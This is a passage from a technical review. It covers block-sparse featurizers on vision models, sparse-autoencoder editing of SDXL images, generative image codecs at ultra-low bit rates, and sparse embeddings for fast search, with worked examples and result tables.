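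The team expects that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would split lighting into many directions, but they report no such comparison for the rendered objects. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) provide some outside support for separate perceptual blocks. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, they trained featurizers on DINOv3 and CLIP and tested them on artificial images that varied in colour, position, orientation, fineness of pattern and shape. They report finding dedicated blocks for each of these properties, but give no scores.

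### Does each block hold one concept?

The average dimension of a block equals the average dimension of a concept only if blocks and concepts match one to one. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether they do on artificial data with 128 known features, most of them of the same kinds that Fel's team had used. Their featurizer had 256 blocks of three directions each, with four blocks active at a time. This should have been ideal, because every data point combined four features of at most three dimensions each.

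A single block reproduced 77% of a feature's variation on average, compared with 36% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. Ten training runs from different starting points showed that a single block missed the rest because some features were split between two blocks, which covered nearly separate dimensions. Segments and spheres nearly always fitted into one block, but some other shapes split. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one run, but changing the number of blocks didn't prevent the splits.

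Some blocks also merged up to three unrelated one-dimensional features, which makes concepts look larger than they are. Splitting makes them look smaller, so the two errors could offset each other in an average of three dimensions.

Blocks of several sizes might solve the merging problem, since each feature could be assigned a block of the right size. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried four ways of doing this, and training failed each time. When they ranked blocks by their norms, blocks with three directions were selected too often, because more directions usually add up to a larger norm. When they divided each norm by the square root of the block's size, single directions were selected too often instead. They had more success against splitting with a rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

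In DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were split among several blocks, and removing blocks affected a chosen feature only when quite a few were removed at once. If that is typical, a concept in these models may well need more numbers than any one block contains.

A block also doesn't necessarily have a single meaning. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) trained featurizers with 75 blocks on DINOv3, using outlines of labelled objects. They then had a language model judge whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning, such as a kind of object, a part or a material. When they used the labels only in the training loss, 68% of the pairs did. When they also used the labels to choose the blocks' starting directions and adjusted the weight of the object losses during training, 93% did. Some mixing is expected with so few blocks,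 but the gap shows that grouping directions does not by itself put one concept in each group.

Other methods let the number of values vary from case to case. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a sparse autoencoder on *matching pursuit*. It picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Users can stop after any number of steps, and another step never makes the reconstruction worse. A concept with several dimensions could then appear as a broad feature followed by refinements, much like "animal" followed by "bird", instead of as a block. But a plain list of these steps needs a separate label for each one, so it would use more labels than a block when the same directions keep occurring together.

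In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) keep the blocks but penalise the strength of each direction inside them, so that a block can shrink to the number of dimensions its feature needs. They developed the method for language models, but applying it to DINOv3 could show whether three dimensions remain when extra ones are penalised.

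### Would another model give the same number?

Fel's team measured only patch tokens, at one layer of one model. In their blog post, they suggest that the low number is unsurprising because photographs are flat projections of a three-dimensional world, but they don't call this a final answer. The explanation is plausible for an object's orientation, but less so for its colour, texture or species, which can vary in many ways unrelated to the three dimensions of space.

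The number of dimensions a concept needs probably depends on the layer. In DINOv2, the directions for position spanned many dimensions in the early layers but lay close to a plane by the last layer, so measuring only the last layer would give two dimensions, far fewer than position took up earlier.

There is little evidence from other models. Jerpelea and Ananthram settled on blocks of three for both DINOv3 and CLIP after trying many configurations, which suggests that small blocks work best for more than one model. But they don't report how much worse the other sizes were or how many dimensions the blocks used. Blocks may also be the wrong unit for other kinds of data. Michael Byun of Goodfire, the company where Fel's team developed the method, suggests in TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) that a music model might represent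 a melody the same way in any key.

The estimate also comes from the people who proposed the method, and it depends on the additive model of Bhalla and colleagues. Outside researchers have confirmed on artificial data that blocks recover multidimensional features better than single directions do, but they have not yet repeated the dimension measurement on DINOv3. Repeating it at every layer, with both the stable and the effective rank, would show whether "about three" describes visual concepts in general or only the strongest directions at the end of this network.

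## SDXL: changing what is in a picture and changing how it looks

DINOv3 has a block of directions that follows sunlight, so the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing that feature and holding everything else fixed. Any difference in the output must then come from that change. Image generators suit this test because their output is a picture, so people can see whether an edit changed what is in it or how it looks. Much of this work uses SDXL, an open text-to-image model from 2023, and SDXL Turbo, a faster version derived from it.

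### From noise to a picture

SDXL generates a small grid of numbers, which a separate image decoder turns into pixels. The grid starts as random noise. At each step, the main network, a *U-net*, takes the grid and the prompt and estimates the noise in the grid. The program then removes some of it. SDXL typically takes 20 or more steps, while SDXL Turbo takes one to four.

The U-net shrinks the grid and then enlarges it. At 11 points in the U-net, a stack of transformer layers lets each grid position take in information from the other positions and from the words of the prompt. Papers call each stack a "transformer block", but these blocks are unrelated to the blocks of directions in a block-sparse featurizer.

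Each stack adds an update $\Delta D_{ij}$ to the vector at row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. To edit a picture during generation, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction $f$ to this update:

$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

The map $A$ sets the strength of the edit at each position and is zero where there is no edit. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The edited and unedited pictures use the same starting noise and prompt, so any difference between them must come from the edit.

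Olson and colleagues instead edited features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, a related generator. This changes the description available to every grid position, so the edit alone can't target one corner of the picture.

### Composition, detail and style in different stacks

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the four of SDXL Turbo's 11 stacks that changed pictures most when switched off. Removing down.2.1 changed the sizes, orientations and framing of objects, while removing up.0.1 took away most colour and texture. Removing up.0.0 mainly affected local details, and the effect of removing mid.0 was hard to describe.

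The team then measured what the learned features respond to and what they produce. For colour, they measured how far the pixels where a feature was active were from that feature's average colour. A small distance means that the feature responds mainly to one colour. For texture, they switched on one feature with an empty prompt and used CLIP to measure how well the resulting picture matched the word "texture".

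| Stack | Apparent role | Colour distance | Texture score | Variance explained by 10 features | By 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 86.2 | 0.16 | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 84.7 | 0.14 | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 86.3 | 0.18 | 64.2% | 70.6% |
| up.0.1 | Colour and style | 73.8 | 0.20 | 67.1% | 74.2% |

Random pictures scored 90.7 for colour and 0.13 for texture, and photographs of real textures scored 0.18 for texture. The differences are in the expected direction, but the colour scores of individual features vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 in up.0.1.

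The researchers again chose the number of active features. They used 10 of the dictionary's 5,120 features for many of their illustrations and 160 for their most faithful autoencoders. These counts apply to each of the 256 positions in a 16-by-16 grid, so the larger setting allows 40,960 activations per picture in each stack.

The four autoencoders are the same type and size, so their fidelity is easier to compare than in the studies of CLIP and GPT-2. The style stack needed 20 features to reach the fidelity that the composition stack reached with 10, which weakly supports the idea that appearance takes a denser code than content. But fidelity was lower for the local-detail stack than for the style stack, and lowest for mid.0. Variance explained also doesn't measure importance to the picture. Replacing the composition stack's update with its ten-feature copy altered pictures more than doing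 the same in the style stack, even though the composition stack's copy was more faithful.

### Transferring a pig's features to a bunny

To test which features cause a particular change, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same sentence with "bunny" instead of "pig". They used an image segmentation model to outline the animal in each picture. While generating the bunny, they added features that were stronger in the pig and subtracted features that were stronger in the bunny, which produced an animal with traits of both.

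They repeated this for nine kinds of edit, using 296 hand-checked pairs. They scored each result by how well it matched the new prompt and how much it changed the original picture. For the same amount of change, edits made with autoencoder features matched the new prompt better than edits made with individual neurons or by adding the whole difference between the activations. This held for every kind of edit except deleting an object. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

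Most of the features selected for changing colour, material, background or style came from up.0.1. Most of those selected for changing, adding or deleting objects, or for changing content or pose, came from up.0.0. Few came from the composition stack, which surprised the team because editing it by hand had large effects. One possible reason is that two pictures made with the same noise and almost the same prompt already have similar compositions, so the method has little difference in composition to use when selecting features.

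### Switching features on and off

If a feature in the composition stack stands for a thing, switching it on should add that thing. Surkov and colleagues tested this by switching on one feature at a time, with an empty prompt and every other feature in the stack turned off. They had the language model GPT-4o describe each feature from pictures that activated it, then used CLIP to compare the descriptions with the new pictures. The average similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures that naturally activated the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. Features in this stack can therefore produce much of what they respond to. Features in up.0.1 produced texture-like pictures instead.

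Weakening features gives less direct evidence. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue, weakening one composition feature removed a string of lights, and weakening another removed people in the background. But the edit added −6 times the feature's original contribution, when −1 times would have cancelled it, so the feature ended up at −5 times its original strength. This shows that the feature's direction affects the picture, but not that the lights depended on the feature at its normal strength.

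Pushing a feature's strength below zero was more informative for the style features, because a single direction often had opposite effects at its two extremes. Weakening one feature added light and strengthening it added shadow, while another ranged from blue to orange.

Single directions can also change a chosen property of an object. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, edited newer image generators built from transformers instead of a U-net. To find a feature that would turn a dress red, they embedded the image patches that most strongly activated each feature and compared those embeddings with the embedding of "red dress" minus that of "dress". Without the subtraction, the search could return a feature for dresses instead of red. They then added the feature's direction inside the dress's outline.

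The researchers' benchmark has 1,000 cases covering colour, material, pattern and other local properties. The best result was 86% of the improvement from a method that could use activations from a picture already showing the desired change. The researchers chose the best strength for each case afterwards, so a user who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse. Still, the result shows that appearance edits don't always need several coordinates, since a single coordinate can add "red" just as it can add an object.

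### Moving within a pretzel

Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on SDXL and used it to vary things already in the picture, whereas switching a feature on doesn't control which version of a thing appears. They found a block of 16 directions for pretzels. They asked SDXL for a picture of a pretzel and held the block at one chosen value through four steps of generation. The values had all occurred in real activations, and different values produced different-looking pretzels.

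At one grid position, with $D_g$ for the block's directions, $z_g$ for its current values and $z_g^*$ for the chosen ones, such an edit can be written as

$$x' = x + D_g\,(z_g^* - z_g)$$

The contributions of all the other blocks stay as they were at that point, although later layers can still react to the edit.

An invented block with two numbers shows how this differs from adding a direction. Suppose that real pretzels lie on a quarter circle of radius 5, with soft pretzels at one end and crunchy ones at the other. The norm measures how strongly the pretzel is present:

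| Edit | Block values | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pretzel, no edit | (5, 0) | 5.0 |
| Crunchy pretzel | (0, 5) | 5.0 |
| Halfway along the curve | (3.5, 3.5) | 5.0 |
| Halfway along a straight line | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.5 |
| Soft pretzel plus the full crunchy direction | (5, 5) | 7.1 |

Following the curve changes the kind of pretzel without changing how strongly it is present. Both straight edits change presence as well as appearance. Moving along the straight line weakens the pretzel partway, and adding the crunchy direction makes it stronger than any real pretzel.

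Fel's team used a *Kohonen map* to follow the curved shapes of real blocks. This is a grid of points that an algorithm stretches over a cloud of data so that neighbouring grid points stay close together. They fitted one map to each of three blocks, for hats, men and coffee, and generated one picture for every grid point. Pictures from the same region of the grid looked similar, so the block's values are organised in a way that affects what SDXL draws. But the grid's axes had no clear meaning, so a user could not adjust one axis to make a hat darker and another to make it wider.

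The prompt already named the object in each case, so the experiment tests variation within a concept but not whether the block can add that concept to an unrelated picture. A more decisive experiment would set a block to several values in pictures without pretzels, then check whether its norm determines if a pretzel appears and its position on the curve determines what kind.

### Is following the curve better than a straight line?

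Fel and colleagues say that single directions fail to capture these shapes, but they give no measurements comparing the two kinds of steering in SDXL. They also infer from the method's assumptions, without measuring it, that their edited activations stay among realistic ones. This could be wrong if, for example, a grid point lies in a gap between real activations.

The closest visual comparison comes from a much simpler model, a network that predicts the next frame of a game in which a car climbs a hill. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved this network's activations from those for one car position to those for another. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve of real activations, but when they followed a straight line, the car became blurred or its position ambiguous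 before it jumped to the destination.

How much this matters depends on how sharply the activations curve and how far the edit goes. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial data and found that straight-line steering worked much worse once the curvature was high, and that stronger edits widened the gap. A short step along a gentle curve is nearly straight, which may be why the single directions in *D-Scope* worked as well as they did. Nobody has reported how sharply the pretzel or hat shapes curve compared with this artificial data.

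### Where content and appearance overlap

Edits to appearance tend to stay local, while edits to composition, such as adding or removing an object, often change the surroundings too. Surkov and colleagues pushed features in the negative direction at five times their normal contribution and measured the average change in pixel colour, on a scale up to 765. For the style stack, pixels changed by 73 where the feature was active and 16 elsewhere. For the composition stack, they changed by 124 and 94. (The caption of their table swaps the two regions, but it is clear from their text that the larger changes were inside the active area.)

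Even a local edit can change the rest of the picture if it is too strong. In one example from *D-Scope*, doubling the strength of a "red dress" edit made the dress no redder by the team's measure, but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. Contrasting "red dress" with "dress" improved the average edit, but did not consistently protect the rest of the picture.

The division between the stacks is also incomplete. The composition stack has features for wooden textures, fabric folds and cartoon styles, and a "tiger texture" feature in the style stack activates on pictures of tigers. Fel's team found the hat, man and coffee blocks in the composition stack, so moving within them may change shape and framing as well as surface appearance.

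An edit's effect also depends on when it is made. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that local edits could rearrange a scene early in generation but not halfway through. Adding a "book" feature to the upper left of one picture at the halfway point turned a teacup there into a book but didn't move the large book that filled most of the scene. Applying features to the whole picture at that point changed its style but not its layout. The layout was fixed before the objects or the style, so generation doesn't simply settle content first and appearance second.

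Most of these demonstrations are selected pictures. Surkov and colleagues also showed the first and last few features of each dictionary, which is effectively a random sample. Fel's team showed four objects and did not say how many other blocks could be steered as well.

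## Image codecs and search indexes: the cost of content and of appearance

The edits to SDXL suggest that a generator can produce a convincing appearance when given a picture's contents. A sender could therefore transmit the contents in a few bits and let a generator at the other end supply the appearance. Image compression is the natural place to test this, because engineers in that field measure how many bits each image takes.

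A *codec* is a program that compresses images and restores them. Its *bit rate* is the size of the compressed file divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bits per pixel, eight each for red, green and blue. *Distortion* is the average difference between the original and the restored image. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixels, which engineers often convert to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

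$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here 255 is the largest value a pixel can have. A higher PSNR is better, and doubling the squared error lowers it by 3 decibels.

### JPEG as sparse coding

The JPEG image format exploits sparsity in low-level patterns and does not represent objects. It cuts the image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each square as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform square to a fine check. JPEG then divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are usually larger for finer patterns, where people notice errors less.

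A single row of eight pixels is enough to see why this works. Suppose the brightness rises smoothly from 65 to 135 in steps of 10. After subtracting 128 from every pixel, as JPEG does, the transform gives these weights:

| Pattern, from coarse to fine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −79.2 | −64.4 | 0 | −6.7 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Divided by 16 and rounded | −5 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

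All eight pixels differ, but each can be reconstructed from just two numbers to within four brightness levels, with a PSNR of about 40 decibels. The six zeros take up very little space because JPEG encodes runs of zeros together.

This is a sparse code with a fixed dictionary. There are 64 patterns for 64 pixels, so each square has only one exact description, and finding it requires no search. In a smooth area, most weights round to zero. The exception is pattern 0, which records the average brightness. Every square has an average brightness, so pattern 0 behaves much like an always-on feature. The code becomes less sparse as fidelity increases, as it does for activations. With a step of 2 instead of 16, four weights in the example would stay nonzero.

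### Realism as a third quantity

When bits are scarce, minimising squared error produces blur. Suppose the file doesn't record which of two neighbouring pixels a dark hair crosses. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is a grey smear over both, which is wrong either way and doesn't look like a real hair.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added realism to the classical theory. They define the lowest bit rate that can meet two conditions at once:

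$$R(D,P) = \min_{p_{\hat X|X}} I(X;\hat X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \le P$$

$X$ is the original image and $\hat X$ the restored one. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that one contains about the other. $\Delta$ is the distortion, which must average no more than $D$. In the last condition, $d$ measures how far the distribution of restored images is from that of the originals, and $P$ is the largest gap allowed. Without this condition, the formula is Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function.

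Realism in this sense doesn't require any resemblance to the original, so a codec that returned random photographs would have perfect realism. Realism can therefore conflict with fidelity to one image. Blau and Michaeli solve a simple case exactly, in which 10% of the dots in a stream are black and the codec can't send any bits. The codec is most accurate if it makes every dot white, which is wrong 10% of the time, but the result never looks like the source. To match the source's statistics, it has to make a random 10% of dots black. A dot and its copy then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

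For squared error, they prove that perfect realism is possible with at most double the distortion at the same bit rate. A decoder can achieve this by randomly picking one of the images that fit the compressed file, weighted by probability, instead of averaging them. The chosen image is, in expectation, as far from the average as the original is, so the expected squared error doubles, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by 3 decibels.

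The conflict is strongest at low bit rates and disappears when compression is lossless. It holds for nearly every measure of distortion, so a similarity measure closer to human judgement wouldn't remove it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes it as a conflict between reproducing an individual image and matching the statistics of the source.

Neither squared error nor realism measures content. Shifting every blade of grass by a few pixels could cause as much squared error as replacing a small dog with a cat, and both images could look entirely real. Tests of generative codecs therefore need to score pixel error, realism and content separately.

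### Perceptual and semantic compression

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) drew a related distinction between two kinds of compression in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which introduced the design that SDXL follows. *Perceptual compression* discards fine detail that people hardly notice and barely changes the meaning. *Semantic compression* goes further by learning how objects and scenes are composed. An autoencoder does the perceptual part, and a generator that works on the autoencoder's output learns the semantic part.

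The autoencoder's output is compact but not organised by concept. One such autoencoder turns a 512-by-512 image, which has 786,432 numbers, into a grid of 16,384. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, trained a linear classifier on the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. Its ImageNet accuracy was 5.6%, compared with 86.0% for DINOv2's summary token. The objects must still be represented in the autoencoder's output, since the decoder can redraw them, but a linear classifier can rarely identify them.

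### A caption and a few visual codes

*Towards Image Compression with Perfect Realism at Ultra-Low Bitrates* (Careil, Muckley and colleagues, 2024) describes PerCo, a codec that sends a coarse grid of visual codes and a caption of up to 32 tokens written by an image-captioning model. To make the grid, a small network shrinks the autoencoder's output and replaces the vector at each position with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A grid of $h$ by $w$ positions with $V$ possible codes takes $hw\log_2 V$ bits. To reconstruct the image, a generator starts from noise and uses the caption and the grid as guides.

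A 512-by-512 image has 262,144 pixels, so at 0.003 bits per pixel the whole file takes about 786 bits, or 98 bytes, the size of a 98-character caption in plain text. At 0.1 bits per pixel, the same image takes about 26,200 bits.

PerCo's captions average 0.00219 bits per pixel, or about 574 bits for an image of this size. At the codec's lowest setting, 0.0032 bits per pixel, the caption takes up about two-thirds of the file. The remaining 265 bits would be enough for an 8-by-8 grid with 16 possible codes at each position. At 0.1 bits per pixel, the caption takes up about 2% of the file, and the visual codes take up nearly all the rest.

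Careil and colleagues also replaced the caption with a compressed image embedding. They split the embedding into 16 pieces and encoded each with one of 1,024 codes, 160 bits in total. The reconstructed images were competitive, though slightly less similar to the originals at high bit rates.

To find out what PerCo loses at its low bit rate, the team compared it with its own autoencoder, which restores images from unrounded numbers. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 2 bits per pixel, nearly 180 times as many as PerCo used in this test.

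| Measure | Better if | Autoencoder, 2 bits per pixel | PerCo, 0.011 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original (SSIM) | Higher | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Distance from the original in a network's features (LPIPS) | Lower | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Distance from the statistics of the originals (FID) | Lower | 0.67 | 4.42 |
| Overlap with the original's labelled regions (mIoU) | Higher | 51.0 | 46.6 |
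| Match with a person's caption (CLIP score) | Higher | 30.2 | 29.1 |

The two content scores, at the bottom, fall much less than the similarity scores at the top. The scales differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a second experiment is consistent with this result. PerCo can exaggerate the caption's influence by estimating the noise with and without the caption and tripling the difference. Compared with no exaggeration, this raised region overlap, a measure of content, from 30.8 to 46.6 without using extra bits, while structural similarity stayed at 0.58.

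The caption mainly determines what is in the picture, and the grid determines where it is and how it looks. Without the informative caption, realism and the match with human captions became much worse, but region overlap stayed similar. With the caption alone, the match with human captions held up, but regions no longer lined up with the original. An earlier codec, Text-Sketch, sent a caption and an outline drawing, and its pictures often had the wrong colours because outlines contain little information about colour.

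PerCo also shows the trade-off that Blau and Michaeli predict. At low bit rates, drawing the picture in more steps increased realism but reduced structural similarity. At high bit rates, the number of steps hardly mattered.

These bit rates leave out the decoder, which contains most of the knowledge about what things look like. PerCo's generator has 1.4 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 22 billion bits, the same as 28 million images compressed to 786 bits each. The description length of an activation has the same problem if it leaves out the dictionary.

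### From a caption to 16 bits

Codecs from 2025 improved on PerCo's weak point, similarity to the original. *Your Demands Deserve More Bits* (2025) confirms that, at ultra-low rates, conventional compression with the VVC video standard does better than PerCo on fidelity but worse on realism and content. *Ultra Lowrate Image Compression with Semantic Residual Coding and Compression-aware Diffusion* (2025) introduced ResULIC, which aims to send only the part of the description that the visual codes don't already convey. On the 24 photographs of the Kodak test set, it needed 52% fewer bits than PerCo for the same PSNR and 41.5% fewer for the same LPIPS. *Dual-Representation Image Compression at Ultra-Low Bitrates via Explicit Semantics and Implicit Textures* (2026) also reports gains in both pixel accuracy and perceptual quality. These gains are consistent with Blau and Michaeli's limit, which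 applies to the best possible codec, because a codec that falls short of the limit can still improve on both counts.

Zhang and colleagues ran several codecs at lower bitrates than their designers had tested. The pictures drifted from the originals, and objects in them became deformed or vanished, which the team calls *semantic collapse*. They trace this partly to the training losses. In one codec, they measured the direction in which each loss pushed the decoder. Squared error and LPIPS mostly pushed it in similar directions, but both were nearly at right angles to losses based on recognition models such as CLIP and DINOv2. As the bitrate fell, they opposed those losses more often.

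The team also compressed images with three comparable generators, one working on pixels, one on the output of a standard autoencoder, and one on features from a recognition model. The pixel version gave the lowest distortion, the autoencoder version gave the best perceptual similarity at moderate bit rates, and the feature version preserved content with the fewest bits.

The RAE-CoD codec generates DINOv3 features and then turns them into pixels. At its lowest setting, it describes a 256-by-256 image with a 2-by-2 grid of codes, each with 16 possible values, for a total of 16 bits, or 0.00024 bits per pixel. Only 65,536 different messages of this length exist, so each must stand for many different photographs.

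Zhang and colleagues used a vision-language model to evaluate the restored pictures. The model first listed what it could recognise in each one without access to the original. Recognisability stayed between 86.7 and 87.2 at every bit rate, on a scale where 100 is the original and 0 is the same image as a JPEG of the lowest quality. A separate score for agreement with the original's contents fell from 61.5 to 17.2 as the bit rate dropped. People preferred RAE-CoD to five other codecs at similar rates, with 64% to 91% of the votes, though only ten people took part.

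Content takes few bits to encode here, but at 16 bits a different random start could still change what an object was or where it stood. About four more bits made the results more stable. Appearance information also helped the codec encode content. With both pixels and DINOv3 features as input, it needed at least 32% fewer bits than with the features alone. But adding a pixel-accuracy loss to a codec that already had a content loss made it less efficient.

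### The right things with the wrong details

These codecs typically fail by producing a picture with the right kinds of things but the wrong details. For example, a photograph of a brown dog on a beach comes back as a different brown dog on a different beach. PerCo can decode one file into several images, and these differ more at 0.003 bits per pixel than at 0.011 because the smaller file specifies less of the picture.

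An over-compressed JPEG has visible blur and squares, so a viewer knows not to trust the details. A codec with perfect realism removes that warning. In the goal Careil and colleagues describe, the original and the copy differ, but nobody can tell which is which.

That goal is unacceptable wherever a small detail can change a decision. In a chest scan, a nodule may cover only a few pixels and be missing from the caption, and a generator that has learned what lungs usually look like may replace it with healthy tissue. In a forensic photograph, the generator may produce a plausible but false face or number plate. A plate with seven characters, each one of 36 letters and digits, takes about 36 bits to specify, more than twice the length of RAE-CoD's shortest message. PerCo's 786 bits are enough to include the plate number, but it is preserved only if the captioning model mentions it. Generative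 codecs at these rates are therefore suitable for previews and decorative pictures, where such changes do no harm, but not for diagnosis, evidence, or scientific measurement.

*Your Demands Deserve More Bits* partly remedies this by letting the user name a region to receive more of the bits. This improves fidelity in that region, but it helps only if someone knows before compression which detail will matter, and in medicine and forensics people often find out afterwards.

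### Searching without redrawing

A search engine doesn't have to redraw an image, so it can discard even more. It stores an embedding for every item and finds those closest to the query's embedding. Dense embeddings with thousands of numbers make this slow and expensive. The common remedy is *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (MRL), which trains a model so that the first 16 or 64 numbers of an embedding can be used as a shorter embedding. Like the Matryoshka autoencoder for CLIP, MRL uses nesting, but its shortened vectors are dense rather than sparse.

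Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, proposed *contrastive sparse representation* (CSR) instead. They leave the embedding model unchanged and train a top-k sparse autoencoder on its output, usually with four times as many entries as the embedding has numbers. To the reconstruction loss they add a contrastive loss over a batch of $B$ codes $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cl}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{z_i^{\top}z_i}}{e^{z_i^{\top}z_i}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{z_i^{\top}z_j}}$$

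The codes have no negative entries, so the product $z_i^{\top}z_j$ is zero only if two items share no active entries. Training therefore pushes different items towards different entries. Search is fast because comparing two codes uses only their active entries.

Wen and colleagues reduced text embeddings of 4,096 numbers to 32 active entries. Scores fell by an average of 0.8 points on three clustering datasets, 2.0 on three classification datasets and 5.9 on three retrieval datasets. They claim a 61-fold speed-up, but the search times they list work out to about 38-fold.

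CSR became much worse with only two or four active entries. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the dictionary's entries then never activated. An entry that is never selected receives no training signal, so it can't recover. To prevent this, *CSRv2* starts with 64 active entries and lowers the number gradually over the first 70% of training. It also uses labels to decide which items should have similar codes, and retrains the embedding model. With two active entries, the share of unused entries fell from over 80% to about 20%.

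They trained all the methods on the same text model and data, and measured search times in a database of a million items:

| Method | Numbers kept or entries active | Average score on six kinds of task | Relative search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 4,096 | 70.0 | 306 |
| MRL | 64 | 61.9 | 17.3 |
| MRL | 16 | 51.9 | 7.8 |
| CSR | 16 | 62.8 | 3.5 |
| CSRv2 | 16 | 65.8 | 3.5 |
| CSR | 2 | 44.3 | 1.0 |
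| CSRv2 | 2 | 58.4 | 1.0 |

Two active entries thus outperform a dense vector of 16 numbers. The comparison slightly favors the sparse codes, because each active entry needs a position as well as a value. With 32 bits for the value and 14 for the position among 16,384 entries, two entries take 92 bits. A dense vector of 16 numbers takes 512 bits, and the original vector takes 131,072. A million items therefore take roughly 12 megabytes, 64 megabytes and 16 gigabytes, respectively.

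### Which searches lose most

The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the scores for two text models, before compression and with two active entries under CSRv2:

| Task | e5-Mistral-7B | Two entries | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Two entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 80.7 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Clustering | 51.6 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| Retrieval | 49.4 | 37.5 | 58.4 | 23.9 |
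| Sentence similarity | 84.1 | 73.8 | 88.6 | 74.9 |
| Matching pairs | 91.8 | 62.5 | 91.4 | 75.2 |
| Reranking | 69.5 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 59.5 |

Retrieval loses the most with Qwen3, while pair matching, such as finding duplicate questions, loses the most with e5-Mistral. Both tasks require telling apart items on the same subject, while classification often requires only identifying the subject. But reranking also compares similar items and loses much less, so the difficulty of the distinctions can't be the whole explanation, and the embedding model clearly matters too.

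For images, the contrast between categories and details is clearer. Guo and colleagues measured how often an image and its nearest neighbor in ImageNet had the same label. With the original vectors of 2,048 numbers, the labels matched 71.2% of the time. With 16 active entries, CSR reached 69.2% and CSRv2 70.1%, compared with 67.9% for a dense vector of 16 numbers.

Matching photographs with their captions was much harder. Wen and colleagues reduced the 512 numbers of a CLIP-style model to 64 active entries and checked whether the right match was among the first five results. On the MS COCO collection, without training on it, the success rate fell from 69% to 49% in one direction and from 83% to 62% in the other. MRL did slightly worse. As with the CLIP models with built-in sparsity, the codes may lose the secondary objects that captions mention. Part of the loss may be avoidable, because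 Wen and colleagues found many unused entries in this setting, and the loss was only about 8 to 12 points when they trained on the same collection.

None of these tests measures search by appearance. When Guo and colleagues trained on ImageNet, they treated any two images of the same category as a match, which favours codes that leave out differences in colour, lighting and pose. Someone looking for other photographs of one particular dog, or for a dress in the same shade of green, needs those differences. An accuracy score based on category labels wouldn't show whether the code had kept them.
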